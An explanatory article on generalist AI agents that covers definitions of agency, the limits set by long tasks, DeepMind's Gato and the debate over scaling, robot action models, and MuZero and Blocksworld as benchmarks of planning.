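# Capabilities and Limits of Generalist Action-Taking AI Agents

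## What makes an AI system general, and what makes it an agent

A generalist AI agent is an AI system that can carry out many kinds of task and that acts on the world, mostly by operating software, instead of only answering questions. A user might ask it to book a trip, repair a program or reconcile a set of accounts, and it would open the relevant applications and do the work. Researchers have built artificial agents for decades, mainly for games and robots. Most current agents are large language models connected to software tools, and they are recent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) catalogues 30 widely used products, 24 of which appeared or gained major agent features in 2024 and 2025.

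There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, including very simple devices. Others require planning or the pursuit of a goal over an extended period. Engineers tend to use simpler definitions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

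### The observe-act loop

Suppose a manager asks an agent to move Tuesday's budget meeting because one participant will be travelling. The agent opens the calendar entry to see who is coming, checks their calendars and finds that everyone is free on Thursday at ten. It tries to reserve the usual room but gets an error because another group has booked it. The agent then finds and books a second room, updates the entry, sends new invitations and checks the calendar to confirm the change. Each action depends on what the agent learned from the previous one. A fixed script with no instruction for an occupied room would have stopped at the error or sent the invitations without booking a room.

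Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes the same cycle, in which the system plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs a person's input. The idea is older than language models. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and error, have long divided the world into an agent, which selects actions, and an environment, which responds to them and presents new situations.

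The model is the trained part of an agent, a neural network whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A generalist model performs many kinds of task with one set of weights. Researchers call a model a policy when it chooses actions, because it then maps what the agent has observed to the agent's next action. A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the scaffold (many developers say "harness"), supplies the instructions and tools, turns the model's output into actions such as a calendar request, and passes the results back to the model.

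At each turn, the model can consider only what fits in its context window, the amount of text, images and past actions it can process at once. The record of one rescheduled meeting fits easily, but the record of several days' work may not. The scaffold must then summarise or store the earlier parts, which risks losing a detail that matters later. An agent's abilities therefore depend on both the model and the scaffold, and the same model can be much more capable with some tools than with others.

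Developers train policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, they collect records of experts at work, such as thousands of logs of assistants rearranging meetings, and train the model to reproduce the experts' actions. This only works if such records exist. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task itself, perhaps in a simulated office, and training makes the actions that led to success more likely. This requires no expert demonstrations, but it does require a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded, often a program that checks whether the meeting has moved in the final calendar. Many systems combine the two methods.

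### Breadth, power to act and agency

Discussions of AI agents often conflate three properties. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can perform. Power to act is what it can change without a person carrying out its suggestions. Agency is the degree to which it pursues goals through its own actions. A system can have a lot of any one of these and little of the other two.

A chess program pursues a goal over dozens of moves and adjusts to its opponent's moves, but it can only play chess, and its actions affect only the board. A chatbot without tools can handle a wide range of tasks, such as discussing tax law, translating a poem and drafting a computer program. However, it cannot file a tax return or run the program, and after each answer it waits for the next message.

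A thermostat can act but is not general. It switches a heater on and off without human approval, but it controls only one variable in one building. Whether it also has agency depends on the definition. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) lists four conditions: having a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, having a goal, and adapting outputs to inputs in pursuit of that goal. It argues that whether the thermostat meets them depends on the observer's frame of reference, for example on where the observer draws the boundary. *Discovering Agents* (2022) applies a stricter test, under which an agent would adapt its behavior if its actions had different effects. The thermostat fails because it would keep switching as before if someone altered the heater to cool the room, but the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. The test also generally excludes a trained policy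 with frozen weights. Language models in a scaffold are a less obvious case, because their weights are frozen too, but they may change their next action if a message in the context window says that the heater now cools.

If agency comes in degrees, a thermostat has almost none. It holds to a target that someone else set, and it has one response to being off target.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate real systems from 0 to 5 on several scales. ChatGPT-3.5 without tools and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both score 3 for generality, but Claude scores 3 for its effect on its environment and ChatGPT scores 2. A Waymo self-driving car scores only 2 for generality but 4 for effect. These ratings are two researchers' judgments, not measurements, and the systems are now old, but generality and effect do vary separately in them, as the simpler examples suggest.

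The separation has a limit, because most definitions require an agent to take actions of some kind, and a system that could affect nothing would not qualify. The chess program can act, but only within its game.

### What gives a system more agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to draw a line between agents and other systems. They named four characteristics that tend to increase agency, particularly in combination:

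- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time in order to achieve a goal, or to make predictions far ahead.

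Their own example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the document. A more agentic system receives only the topic. In the meeting example, underspecification is fairly high because the manager named an outcome but no procedure. Directness depends on a setting. Anthropic notes that users of its products can let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. On this account, changing that setting changes how agentic the system is, even though the model stays the same.

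The definition of long-term planning is less satisfactory because it refers to how people designed or trained the system. Chan and colleagues also discuss agency that emerges without anyone building it in, as when models trained only to predict the next piece of text can carry out multi-step tasks. It seems better to judge such systems by what they do than by what they were trained for.

Two other accounts list largely similar properties. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel characterize agents by their autonomy, efficacy (the ability to perceive and causally affect an environment), goal complexity and generality. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, divides "agenticness" into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution.

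| Aspect | Chan and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Shavit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working without instructions or supervision | Underspecification, directness of impact | Autonomy | Independent execution |
| Effect on the world | Directness of impact | Efficacy | No separate component |
| Goals and planning | Goal-directedness, long-term planning | Goal complexity | Goal complexity |
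| Range of tasks | Not included | Generality | Partly in goal and environmental complexity |
| Coping with the unexpected | No separate characteristic | Partly in goal complexity | Adaptability |

The definitions of agency differ most on whether to include breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make generality one of the properties that constitute agency. Shavit and colleagues call agenticness conceptually distinct from generality, but their measure of goal complexity includes how wide a range of goals a system could achieve, and they credit a program that plays every board game with more environmental complexity than one that plays only chess. Chan and colleagues leave breadth out, which is more useful for generalist systems because otherwise a model would gain agency by learning to caption photographs.

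Researchers also differ on autonomy, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat as central to agency. Chan and colleagues give the counterexample of factory robots, which run for long periods without an operator but which they think lack agency because the robots work within strict confines and affect only the intended product.

The accounts also differ on planning. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's leading players, lower for goal complexity than ChatGPT-3.5 because it pursues a single unified goal. But AlphaGo chose its moves by examining their later consequences, which ChatGPT-3.5 mostly did not do, so AlphaGo would presumably rank higher by Chan and colleagues' standard of long-term planning. A single score cannot represent both how complicated a system's task is and how far ahead it plans.

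Deciding which products count as agents requires a threshold. To set one, Staufer and colleagues drew on academic accounts and a scale of autonomy based on the user's role, from operator to observer. They required, among other things, that a product reliably make at least three tool calls on its own from a high-level request, choose its own tools, and have write access to a computer. This threshold is low enough that a product can meet it by rescheduling one meeting.

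### Long tasks and tasks that need planning

The length of a task doesn't determine how much planning it needs. Copying 1,000 customer records by hand from one database into another takes a long time but needs almost no planning, since the same few actions repeat and the order of the records doesn't matter. Moving a meeting takes only a few actions but may need more planning. Suppose the only suitable room on Thursday is taken by a group that could use another room, but that other room becomes free only if a third group moves first. The agent has to work out the order of the moves before it starts to avoid leaving a group without a room.

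Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, define a separate measure for each property. The intrinsic horizon is the smallest number of effective actions an ideal policy would need to finish the task. In their example, buying wireless headphones online for under $200 takes eight, however many attempts a particular agent needs. Compositional depth counts nested sub-goals or conditional branches, and a purely sequential workflow has a depth of 1 at any length. Copying the records therefore has a horizon of at least 1,000 and a depth of 1. An agent that can write programs might do it with a short script, so the horizon also depends on the available actions. The researchers lengthened tasks in their experiments by increasing depth, so the results cannot show whether horizon or depth caused the failures.

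Length is a difficulty even when planning is not. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake, it completes *t* steps with probability *p*^*t*. The number of steps at which its chance of success falls to *s* is then

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

With *s* at one half, 99% accuracy per step allows about 69 steps, and 99.9% allows about 693. To have an even chance of copying 1,000 records without a mistake, counting each record as one step, an agent needs an error rate below roughly one in 1,440.

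*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025), which gives this derivation, tested how well models execute a long task when they don't have to plan it. The researchers gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer directly, even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of having made no errors within 15 turns. Accuracy per step was also not constant, because models made more errors after the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns. Models that reasoned in text before answering did not show this effect, and one of them, GPT-5, executed over 2,100 steps in a single turn. Failure on a long task is therefore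 not in itself evidence that a model cannot plan.

A long run is not evidence of a long task either, because repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty (Wang, Wen and colleagues, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). The paper describes an agent in a simulated company that needed to ask a colleague where some code was, sent the question to the wrong person, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. For this reason, *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats length as a property of the task, separate from the size of the context window. The widely used "time horizon" measures a task by how long a skilled person would need, not how long the agent runs, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) stresses.

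### Four questions to ask of any agent

An agent's goal usually comes from a user, but it may come from a developer, through the reward used in training, or from another model. Willison left the words "set by a user" out of his definition because some agents already receive their goals from other agents. Shavit and colleagues generally assume that humans define the goals, while the top level of goal complexity in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme includes generating new goals. An agent would be showing initiative if it noticed the travel conflict and proposed moving the meeting before anyone asked, whereas moving it on request requires none.

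Agents differ in who or what divides the goal into steps. In many business products, a person lays out the workflow and the model completes individual stages. In other systems, the scaffold prescribes the stages or the model works them out. Two agents may deliver the same finished work even though only one of them had to plan it.

Feedback on a mistake can come immediately or much later. The booking system rejected the occupied room at once, but a shop that orders the wrong stock may not find out for weeks, after making other decisions based on the mistake. In 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, Wang, Wen and colleagues traced the start of the fault to a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence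 against the error before the failure, but in most of those no agent acted on it.

After a task, an agent's weights normally stay the same, and the contents of its context window disappear unless the scaffold saves them. A saved note that the large meeting room needs a day's notice would help next week if the agent finds and reads it. Continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after a model's release, requires more than a file of notes. In an October 2025 interview that Willison quoted, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave the lack of continual learning as one reason agents could not yet replace human workers: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it."

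## Gato: one network trained to imitate experts at 604 tasks

In May 2022 the AI company DeepMind presented Gato, a neural network that could play Atari games, caption photographs, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm, using one set of weights. Earlier researchers had often reused one network design across many tasks but usually trained separate weights for each. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) set out to show that a single network could learn many tasks and then learn more from a little extra data. They largely succeeded in the first aim, but their evidence for the second is weaker.

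### One sequence for words, images and movements

Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Such a network receives a sequence of tokens, which in a language model stand for words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Reed and colleagues converted every kind of data into tokens so that the same network could learn from all of it:

- Text becomes whole numbers from 0 to 31,999, one for each word or piece of a word in a fixed vocabulary.
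- Button presses and other discrete values become whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- Joint torques and other continuous values first go onto a scale from −1 to 1. The program divides that scale into 1,024 equal bins and adds 32,000 to the bin's number. A torque of 0.3 falls into bin 665 and becomes token 32,665.
- Images become square patches of 16 by 16 pixels, read row by row. A small extra network turns each patch directly into a list of numbers that the transformer can process.

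A record of an agent at work then becomes one long sequence. Each time step consists of an observation, a separator and an action, in that order.

### A loss that counts only text and actions

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts. Gato's loss for a batch of sequences is

Loss(θ, *B*) = − Σ Σ *m*(*b*, *l*) · log *p*( *s*(*b*, *l*) | *s*(*b*, 1), …, *s*(*b*, *l* − 1); θ ).

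Here θ stands for the weights and *B* for the batch, which held 512 sequences. The two sums run over every sequence *b* in the batch and every position *l* in a sequence, from 1 to 1,024. The token at that position is *s*(*b*, *l*), and *p* is the probability that the network assigned to it after processing the earlier tokens in the sequence. The mask *m*(*b*, *l*) equals 1 if the token is text or part of an action in the record, and 0 otherwise. For example, the token for an expert's button press adds about 0.1 to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the network gave it a probability of 0.1.

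Because of the mask, Gato took in images and joint angles but was not trained to predict them. The loss therefore did not directly train it to predict what the world would look like after an action, which an agent needs to know in order to plan. The loss did not include rewards either. Success affected training only through the choice of data, since Reed and colleagues found it effective to keep only attempts that scored at least 80% of what the expert could sustain.

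Most of the experts were AI systems. For nearly all the simulated tasks, the researchers trained specialist agents by reinforcement learning and recorded their attempts. These and the robot recordings made up about 85% of the training mix, and text and captioned images made up the rest. The full model had 1.2 billion parameters (individual weights) and took about four days to train on 256 of Google's chips. One participant in the forum discussion *“A Generalist Agent”: New DeepMind Publication* estimated the cost at about $49,000 at rental prices, excluding the cost of training the experts. The researchers limited the model's size because a larger network would have been too slow to control the robot arm in real time.

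### Prompting and acting

Many tasks look alike at the start. For example, a table with three coloured blocks does not show which block should go on top, and Gato received no label naming the task. The researchers therefore began a quarter of the training sequences with a prompt taken from an attempt by the same expert at the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of an attempt, so they tended to show the finished result. In tests on control tasks, the prompt was by default the opening of a successful demonstration.

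After training, Gato ran in the usual observe-act loop. At each step, the program added the new observation to the sequence as tokens. The network then produced an action one token at a time, and the program converted these tokens into a button press or a movement.

Gato's context window of 1,024 tokens held only a short history of the robot's activity. The robot had two cameras, each producing images of 128 by 128 pixels. Each image yielded 8 × 8 = 64 patches, so the two images used 128 tokens per time step, and eight steps of images alone would fill the window. Joint angles, separators and actions also used tokens, so fewer than eight steps fit. The robot's controller ran at 20 steps a second, so the window covered less than 0.4 seconds of a 20-second attempt.

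Two details qualify this calculation. In deployment, Reed and colleagues added a memory from an earlier design, Transformer-XL, which carries internal results over from earlier parts of the sequence. They found it beneficial, although they had not trained Gato with it. On the real robot, they cut the context length to 1, presumably one time step, and had the network produce all the tokens of an action at once to make it fast enough. Each step still took about 0.01 seconds longer than the 0.05 seconds allowed. The arm therefore worked from little more than the current camera images. That can be enough for stacking blocks, where the present position of the arm and blocks largely determines the next sensible movement, but not for a task in which the agent must remember what it did a minute ago.

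### How well Gato did its training tasks

Gato's best-known result is that it scored above 50% on more than 450 of its 604 tasks, on a scale where 0% is the score of an agent acting at random and 100% is the score of the expert for that task. Reed and colleagues averaged 50 attempts per task. Eight of the 604 "tasks" are collections of text and images with no expert score, so the result covers only the control tasks.

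On Atari, Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 of 51 standard games, and more than doubled it in 11. A network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human in 44. Reed and colleagues took the gap as a sign that a larger Gato would do better. The gap also shows that, at this size, learning the other tasks made Gato worse at Atari. Reed and colleagues also reported that Gato's conversation was often superficial or factually wrong.

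The real robot arm had to put a red block on a blue one and ignore a green one. On shapes absent from its training data, Gato succeeded in 50.2% of attempts, against 49% for a specialist network trained by imitation only for this task. Gato's success rate ranged from 24.5% to 76.5% depending on the shapes. In a separate test where the training data included the test shapes, an earlier version of Gato reached 75.6%, against 74.6% for the specialist. Matching a specialist was an achievement for a network that also played Atari, but neither system was reliable.

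### Why 604 tasks were fewer than they sound

Gato's training data was less varied than readers might expect from 604 tasks. Two thirds of the tasks (402) come from DeepMind Lab, the DeepMind Control Suite and Modular RL, and many of those differ only slightly from one another.

| Source | Tasks | What differs between tasks | Average score (random 0, expert 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab (3D rooms) | 254 | For most, mainly wall colours and lighting on almost the same map | 91 |
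| DeepMind Control Suite (simulated bodies) | 110 | The body and movement, each in up to four versions | 64 from direct readings, 26 from images |
| Atari | 79 | The game, or its settings | 31 on standard games, 58 on the others |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 46 | The written instruction | 93 |
| Meta-World (simulated arm) | 45 | The object and movement | 87 |
| Modular RL (simulated bodies) | 38 | Which limbs three basic bodies have | 63 |
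| Procgen (generated games) | 16 | The game | 61 |
| Other control tasks | 8 | Puzzles, stacking and other manipulation | 58 to 84 where reported |
| Text and images | 8 | The dataset | None |

Gato scored high on the largest group of tasks, the DeepMind Lab levels, and low on the standard Atari games, which vary far more than those levels do. If every DeepMind Lab level passed the 50% mark, the pass rate among the remaining control tasks would be closer to 60% than to the overall rate of 75%.

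Gato's single Sokoban task requires looking ahead, because the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gato scored 68, but it had learned by copying an agent that already played well, so the score does not show whether Gato worked out the consequences of its moves.

### How much new data an unfamiliar task required

Reed and colleagues had to fine-tune Gato to teach it a new task, which means training its weights further on examples of that task. They had hoped it could learn from a demonstration in its prompt, but its context window was too short for that, and in early trials prompting on new environments brought no significant improvement.

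The researchers kept four tasks out of training, then fine-tuned a 364-million-parameter version of Gato on between 1 and 1,000 demonstrations of each. They compared it with networks that had trained on less varied data or none. Training on all the other tasks helped most in balancing a pole on a cart and in assembling parts with a simulated arm. For collecting apples in a 3D room, earlier training on similar rooms was enough. For the Atari game Boxing, the network with no earlier training seemed to do best, which suggests that Gato's earlier training was useless or harmful there.

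Gato's most impressive adaptation was learning to stack a blue object on a green one with a real robot arm. After training on 500 human demonstrations, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes to record, plus some simulated ones, it succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts. But Gato had already trained on thousands of recordings of the same arm stacking red on blue. In a related test in simulation, a network trained only on stacking adapted better than the one trained on all the data.

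*Gato's Generalisation*, a critique posted on a forum, concludes that closely related training speeds up learning, while unrelated training has no effect or hinders it. It also argues that four held-out tasks, only one of them from Atari, were too few to demonstrate general ability. Both points seem right. Gato showed that one network could learn many skills, but it gave little evidence that dissimilar skills improved one another.

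### The dispute over scale

Two days after the announcement, Nando de Freitas, a senior DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the paper, wrote on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" In the full thread, which The Next Web printed, he argued that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would come from solving the engineering problems of scale, including bigger and faster models, better memory, more kinds of input and innovative data. He thought researchers did not need to build in rules for handling symbols, because large networks learn to create and manipulate symbols themselves. He also cited Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that make good use of computing power tend to overtake hand-designed ones.

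The paper offered some support for scaling up Gato. Of three versions with 79 million, 364 million and 1.2 billion parameters, the larger ones did better after the same amount of training. In simulated block stacking, larger versions also tended to need fewer new demonstrations. Even the largest was far smaller than PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model from the same year, so it seemed possible to make Gato much larger.

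The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that larger models were still making the old kinds of mistake. Marcus's *The New Science of Alt Intelligence* gave the example of DALL-E 2, an image generator that struggled with "a red cube on top of a blue cube". He argued that success on some problems did not guarantee that the same strategy would solve the rest, and that researchers should learn more from the study of human thinking. Murray Shanahan, a scientist at DeepMind itself, saw very little in Gato to suggest that scale alone would lead to human-level generalisation.

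Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, considered scale necessary but not sufficient, The Decoder reported in *General AI through scaling*. He said machines would also have to predict the effects of sequences of actions and break complex tasks into subtasks, and that nobody yet knew how to make them do so. In *The hype around DeepMind’s new AI model misses what’s actually cool*, an MIT Technology Review article, Jacob Andreas of MIT said that Gato could switch between tasks it had learned, but that a general system would adapt to tasks unlike those in its training. He added that making models bigger would not give them lifelong learning.

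Much of the disagreement was about where an imitator's ability comes from. In the forum discussion of the paper, one participant argued that a bigger Gato would need more demonstrations, which would contain most of the intelligence. Another replied that a network trained to predict experts' actions might learn to adapt or plan internally, even though its weights stay fixed after training. Gato's results could not show who was right because its main scaling test covered only tasks it had trained on.

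Larger models have since done much more than the sceptics' examples from 2022 would suggest. But today's general agents differ from Gato in more than size. Developers trained them first on huge amounts of text, then by reinforcement learning, and gave them tools and much longer context windows. De Freitas can fairly claim to have anticipated some of this, since his thread listed memory and data among the problems to solve. But his slogan predicted less if "scale" is broad enough to include these changes.

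### What robot models kept and what they replaced

Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, most clearly continue Gato's design. Gato's direct successor at DeepMind, *RoboCat* (2023), kept its architecture but dropped games and conversation to focus on robot arms. Users specified the goal with an image. After learning a task, the model generated new practice data, which the researchers added to the next round of training. This reduced the need for outside experts.

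Google's RT-2, also from 2023, made a larger change. Its developers took models already trained on web images and text and trained them further on a mixture of web data and robot recordings. According to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), these models had between 5 and 55 billion parameters, and the robot data came from a collection of about 130,000 recorded attempts. RT-2 still produced movements as tokens, which *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as treating actions as a language. The review also reports that a later model reserved tokens in the vocabulary of Llama, Meta's language model, to represent movements.

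Starting from a pretrained model addressed one of Gato's main weaknesses. Training on text and captions had done little to improve Gato's control of simulated bodies, whereas RT-2 could draw on knowledge from the web when choosing a robot's actions. But the largest RT-2 chose only one to three actions a second, while Reed and colleagues had kept Gato small so that it could choose 20. Some later designs did not represent movements as tokens. RoboFlamingo, for instance, attached a separate network to a vision-language model to output them.

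Researchers still aim to control many kinds of robot with one model. RT-X, a follow-up to RT-2, was trained on data from nine kinds of robot, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* page now advertises a layer "to power any kind of robot". In July, Google DeepMind extended the approach from arms and hands to whole-body control (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). In November it introduced the newest version, which is also a vision-language-action model (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). Video games, which supplied many of Gato's tasks, are now used to test agents built on language models.

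General-purpose models may eventually replace even specialised robot models. Yi Yuqin (2026) reported in the Chinese outlet Huxiu that the release of Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Fable 5.2 in November led some robotics researchers to ask whether such models would make them obsolete.

Gato's mask left out the prediction of observations, which Reed and colleagues suggested as a direction for future work. Other researchers are working on this with world models, which predict how the environment will change, including in response to an action. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey from November, cites at least four reviews of world models for robots. Two of them cover "world-action models", which combine such predictions with the choice of actions.

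## Planning ahead: MuZero, Blocksworld and language models

In 2019, three years before Gato, DeepMind built MuZero, a program that uses learned predictions to choose actions. It plays board games and Atari games by planning in the strict sense, which means it works out the later consequences of possible moves before making one. Each step of that process is explicit in its design, so MuZero is a useful standard of comparison for systems whose planning is harder to see.

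### How MuZero chooses a move

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, also searched through possible moves, but programmers had to supply the rules of each game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces the rules with a neural network that learns what moves lead to. One part of the network turns recent observations, such as the last eight positions in a game of Go, into a set of numbers called the hidden state. Another part takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third part estimates how promising each available move is and how well the game will turn out, which is called the value.

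Before each move, the program builds a tree of possible futures that starts from the present position. It adds one position at a time by running a simulation:

1. Follow the most promising moves through the tree until they lead to a position that the search has not yet examined.
2. Predict the hidden state and reward for that position.
3. Estimate its value.
4. Pass the result back up the tree, and update the average for every move on the path.

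The most promising move *a* is the one with the highest score:

score(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + *c* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*)).

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average result of earlier simulations that included the move, and *P*(*a*) is the probability the network assigned to the move before any search. *N*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried the move, *N* is the total for all moves from that position, and *c* is about 1.25. The second term shrinks each time the search tries the move, so the search concentrates on good moves without ignoring the others.

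The result that goes back up the tree is

*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹*r*ₙ + γⁿ*v*,

where *v* is the value of the new position, *n* is the number of moves needed to reach it, and the *r* terms are the predicted rewards on the way. The discount γ, 0.997 in Atari, makes distant rewards count slightly less. In Go only the final outcome counts, so *G* equals *v*. Suppose three simulations through a move have averaged 0.6, and a fourth finds a strong reply by the opponent that leads to a value of 0.2. The average falls to 0.5, and another move may now look better.

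MuZero runs 800 simulations before each move in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, and favours the moves that the search tried most often. After moving, it observes the new position and searches again. The network learns to predict the moves that the search preferred, as well as the rewards and the eventual results. Its hidden state only has to support these predictions, so it need not resemble the board.

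Without knowing the rules, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Its median score across 57 Atari games was 2,041%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. In Go, searching with its learned model worked about as well as searching with a perfect simulator, even when the searches were a hundred times longer than those used in training. Extra search helped much less in Atari, perhaps because the model's predictions were less accurate. MuZero even played Atari well with a single simulation, when it relied on the network's initial prediction. Training had already built much of the benefit of search into the network, so strong play alone does not show that a system plans when it acts.

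Gato had no such search, nor any other component that compared the results of alternative moves. But a single Gato network handled hundreds of tasks, while each MuZero network learned one game and could not take instructions. Training it also required a score to maximise and a great deal of practice, such as 20 billion frames for each Atari game.

### A problem in which the obvious first move is wrong

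Blocksworld is a puzzle that planning researchers have used for decades. A hand moves blocks around a table one at a time. It can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it, and can stack a block only on another uncovered block. Lifting a block and setting it down count as separate actions.

Suppose block C stands on block A, and block B stands alone. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The obvious first move, putting B on C, achieves half the goal but leaves A at the bottom of the pile. The hand must then take the pile apart and start again, for a total of ten actions. Starting with the other half of the goal also takes ten actions, because after moving C to the table and putting A on B, the hand must remove A to get at B.

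The shortest plan takes six:

1. Lift C off A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The first two actions achieve neither half of the goal, and their benefit appears only later. A planner can discover this by working out where different first moves lead. But putting every block on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up always works, and it requires no search. This method gives the shortest plan here, although it often wastes moves on larger problems. A valid Blocksworld plan is therefore weaker evidence of looking ahead than it may seem.

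### PlanBench and its disguised puzzles

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is designed to test whether language models can plan or merely recall familiar plans. Its main Blocksworld test has 600 problems with three to five blocks. The prompt gives the rules in English and usually includes a solved example, and a program checks whether the model's plan works. In other tests, the model must verify a plan, predict its outcome or revise it after an unexpected change.

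GPT-4, released in 2023, produced a valid plan for 34.3% of the problems. When the researchers gave it a sequence of actions and asked for the resulting arrangement of blocks, it was right only 31.8% of the time. This second failure is especially important because comparing plans by their consequences requires predicting those consequences.

"Mystery Blocksworld" replaces the names of the actions, and of properties such as being on the table, with misleading words or random strings. The underlying problem stays the same, so the change doesn't affect a classical planner, a program that uses a formal description of the rules to search for a valid sequence of actions. But a model that depends on remembered text about stacking blocks should do much worse.

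The models of 2024 did do much worse on the disguised problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that the best ordinary language model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain problems, while none reached 5% on the disguised "Mystery" version. Telling GPT-4 what the disguised terms meant raised its score only to 10%. OpenAI's o1-preview, which wrote out its reasoning before answering, solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It still struggled with larger problems, solving 23.6% of those that needed at least 20 actions. Given 100 impossible goals, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote complete but useless plans for 54. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in both versions, taking about a quarter of a second on each.

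Even in 2026, results on the disguised problems varied widely. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores of 60.5% for Claude 4.6 and 6.2% for GPT-5.2 without a planning program. Differences in how much reasoning the models wrote may explain part of the gap, since the earlier GPT-5 had solved many harder disguised problems in another test.

That test came from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which has since been updated with 2026 models. The test used 45 new problems in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each language model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and each classical planner had up to 30 minutes.

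| System | Type | Standard problems solved (of 360) | Disguised problems solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Language model | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | Classical planner | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | Classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Language model | 157 | 93 |
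| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best planner is narrow and uneven. It solved 44 problems about preparing and serving sandwiches, compared with 31 for the best planner. It solved 16 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, compared with 34 for LAMA. It used far more computing power than the planners, which ran on a single processor core.

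The model's success on disguised problems is hard to explain by memory alone. In its reasoning, the model identified four of the eight domains from their structure, so earlier exposure may have helped there. But in the other four, it solved only seven fewer problems in total when they were disguised. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that their results overturn the earlier finding that language models cannot reliably solve even simple planning tasks. That conclusion seems right for problems whose rules are fully stated.

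### The argument that language models can only react

Some critics thought that the way language models work ruled out planning. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes the popular form of this view, that they are just sophisticated autocomplete. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A language model produces one token at a time, and each token depends only on the text so far.
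2. Training rewards it for predicting the next token, not for reaching a goal.
3. Therefore, when it chooses a token, nothing inside it represents what will come later.
4. Planning requires choosing an action because of what will come later.
5. Therefore, a language model can only react, and any plan it writes is a patchwork of plans from its training data.

Valmeekam and colleagues took a related view in 2024, describing ordinary language models as "approximate retrievers". They thought o1 might instead be an approximate reasoner. The collapse of the older models on Mystery Blocksworld fits the retrieval view well.

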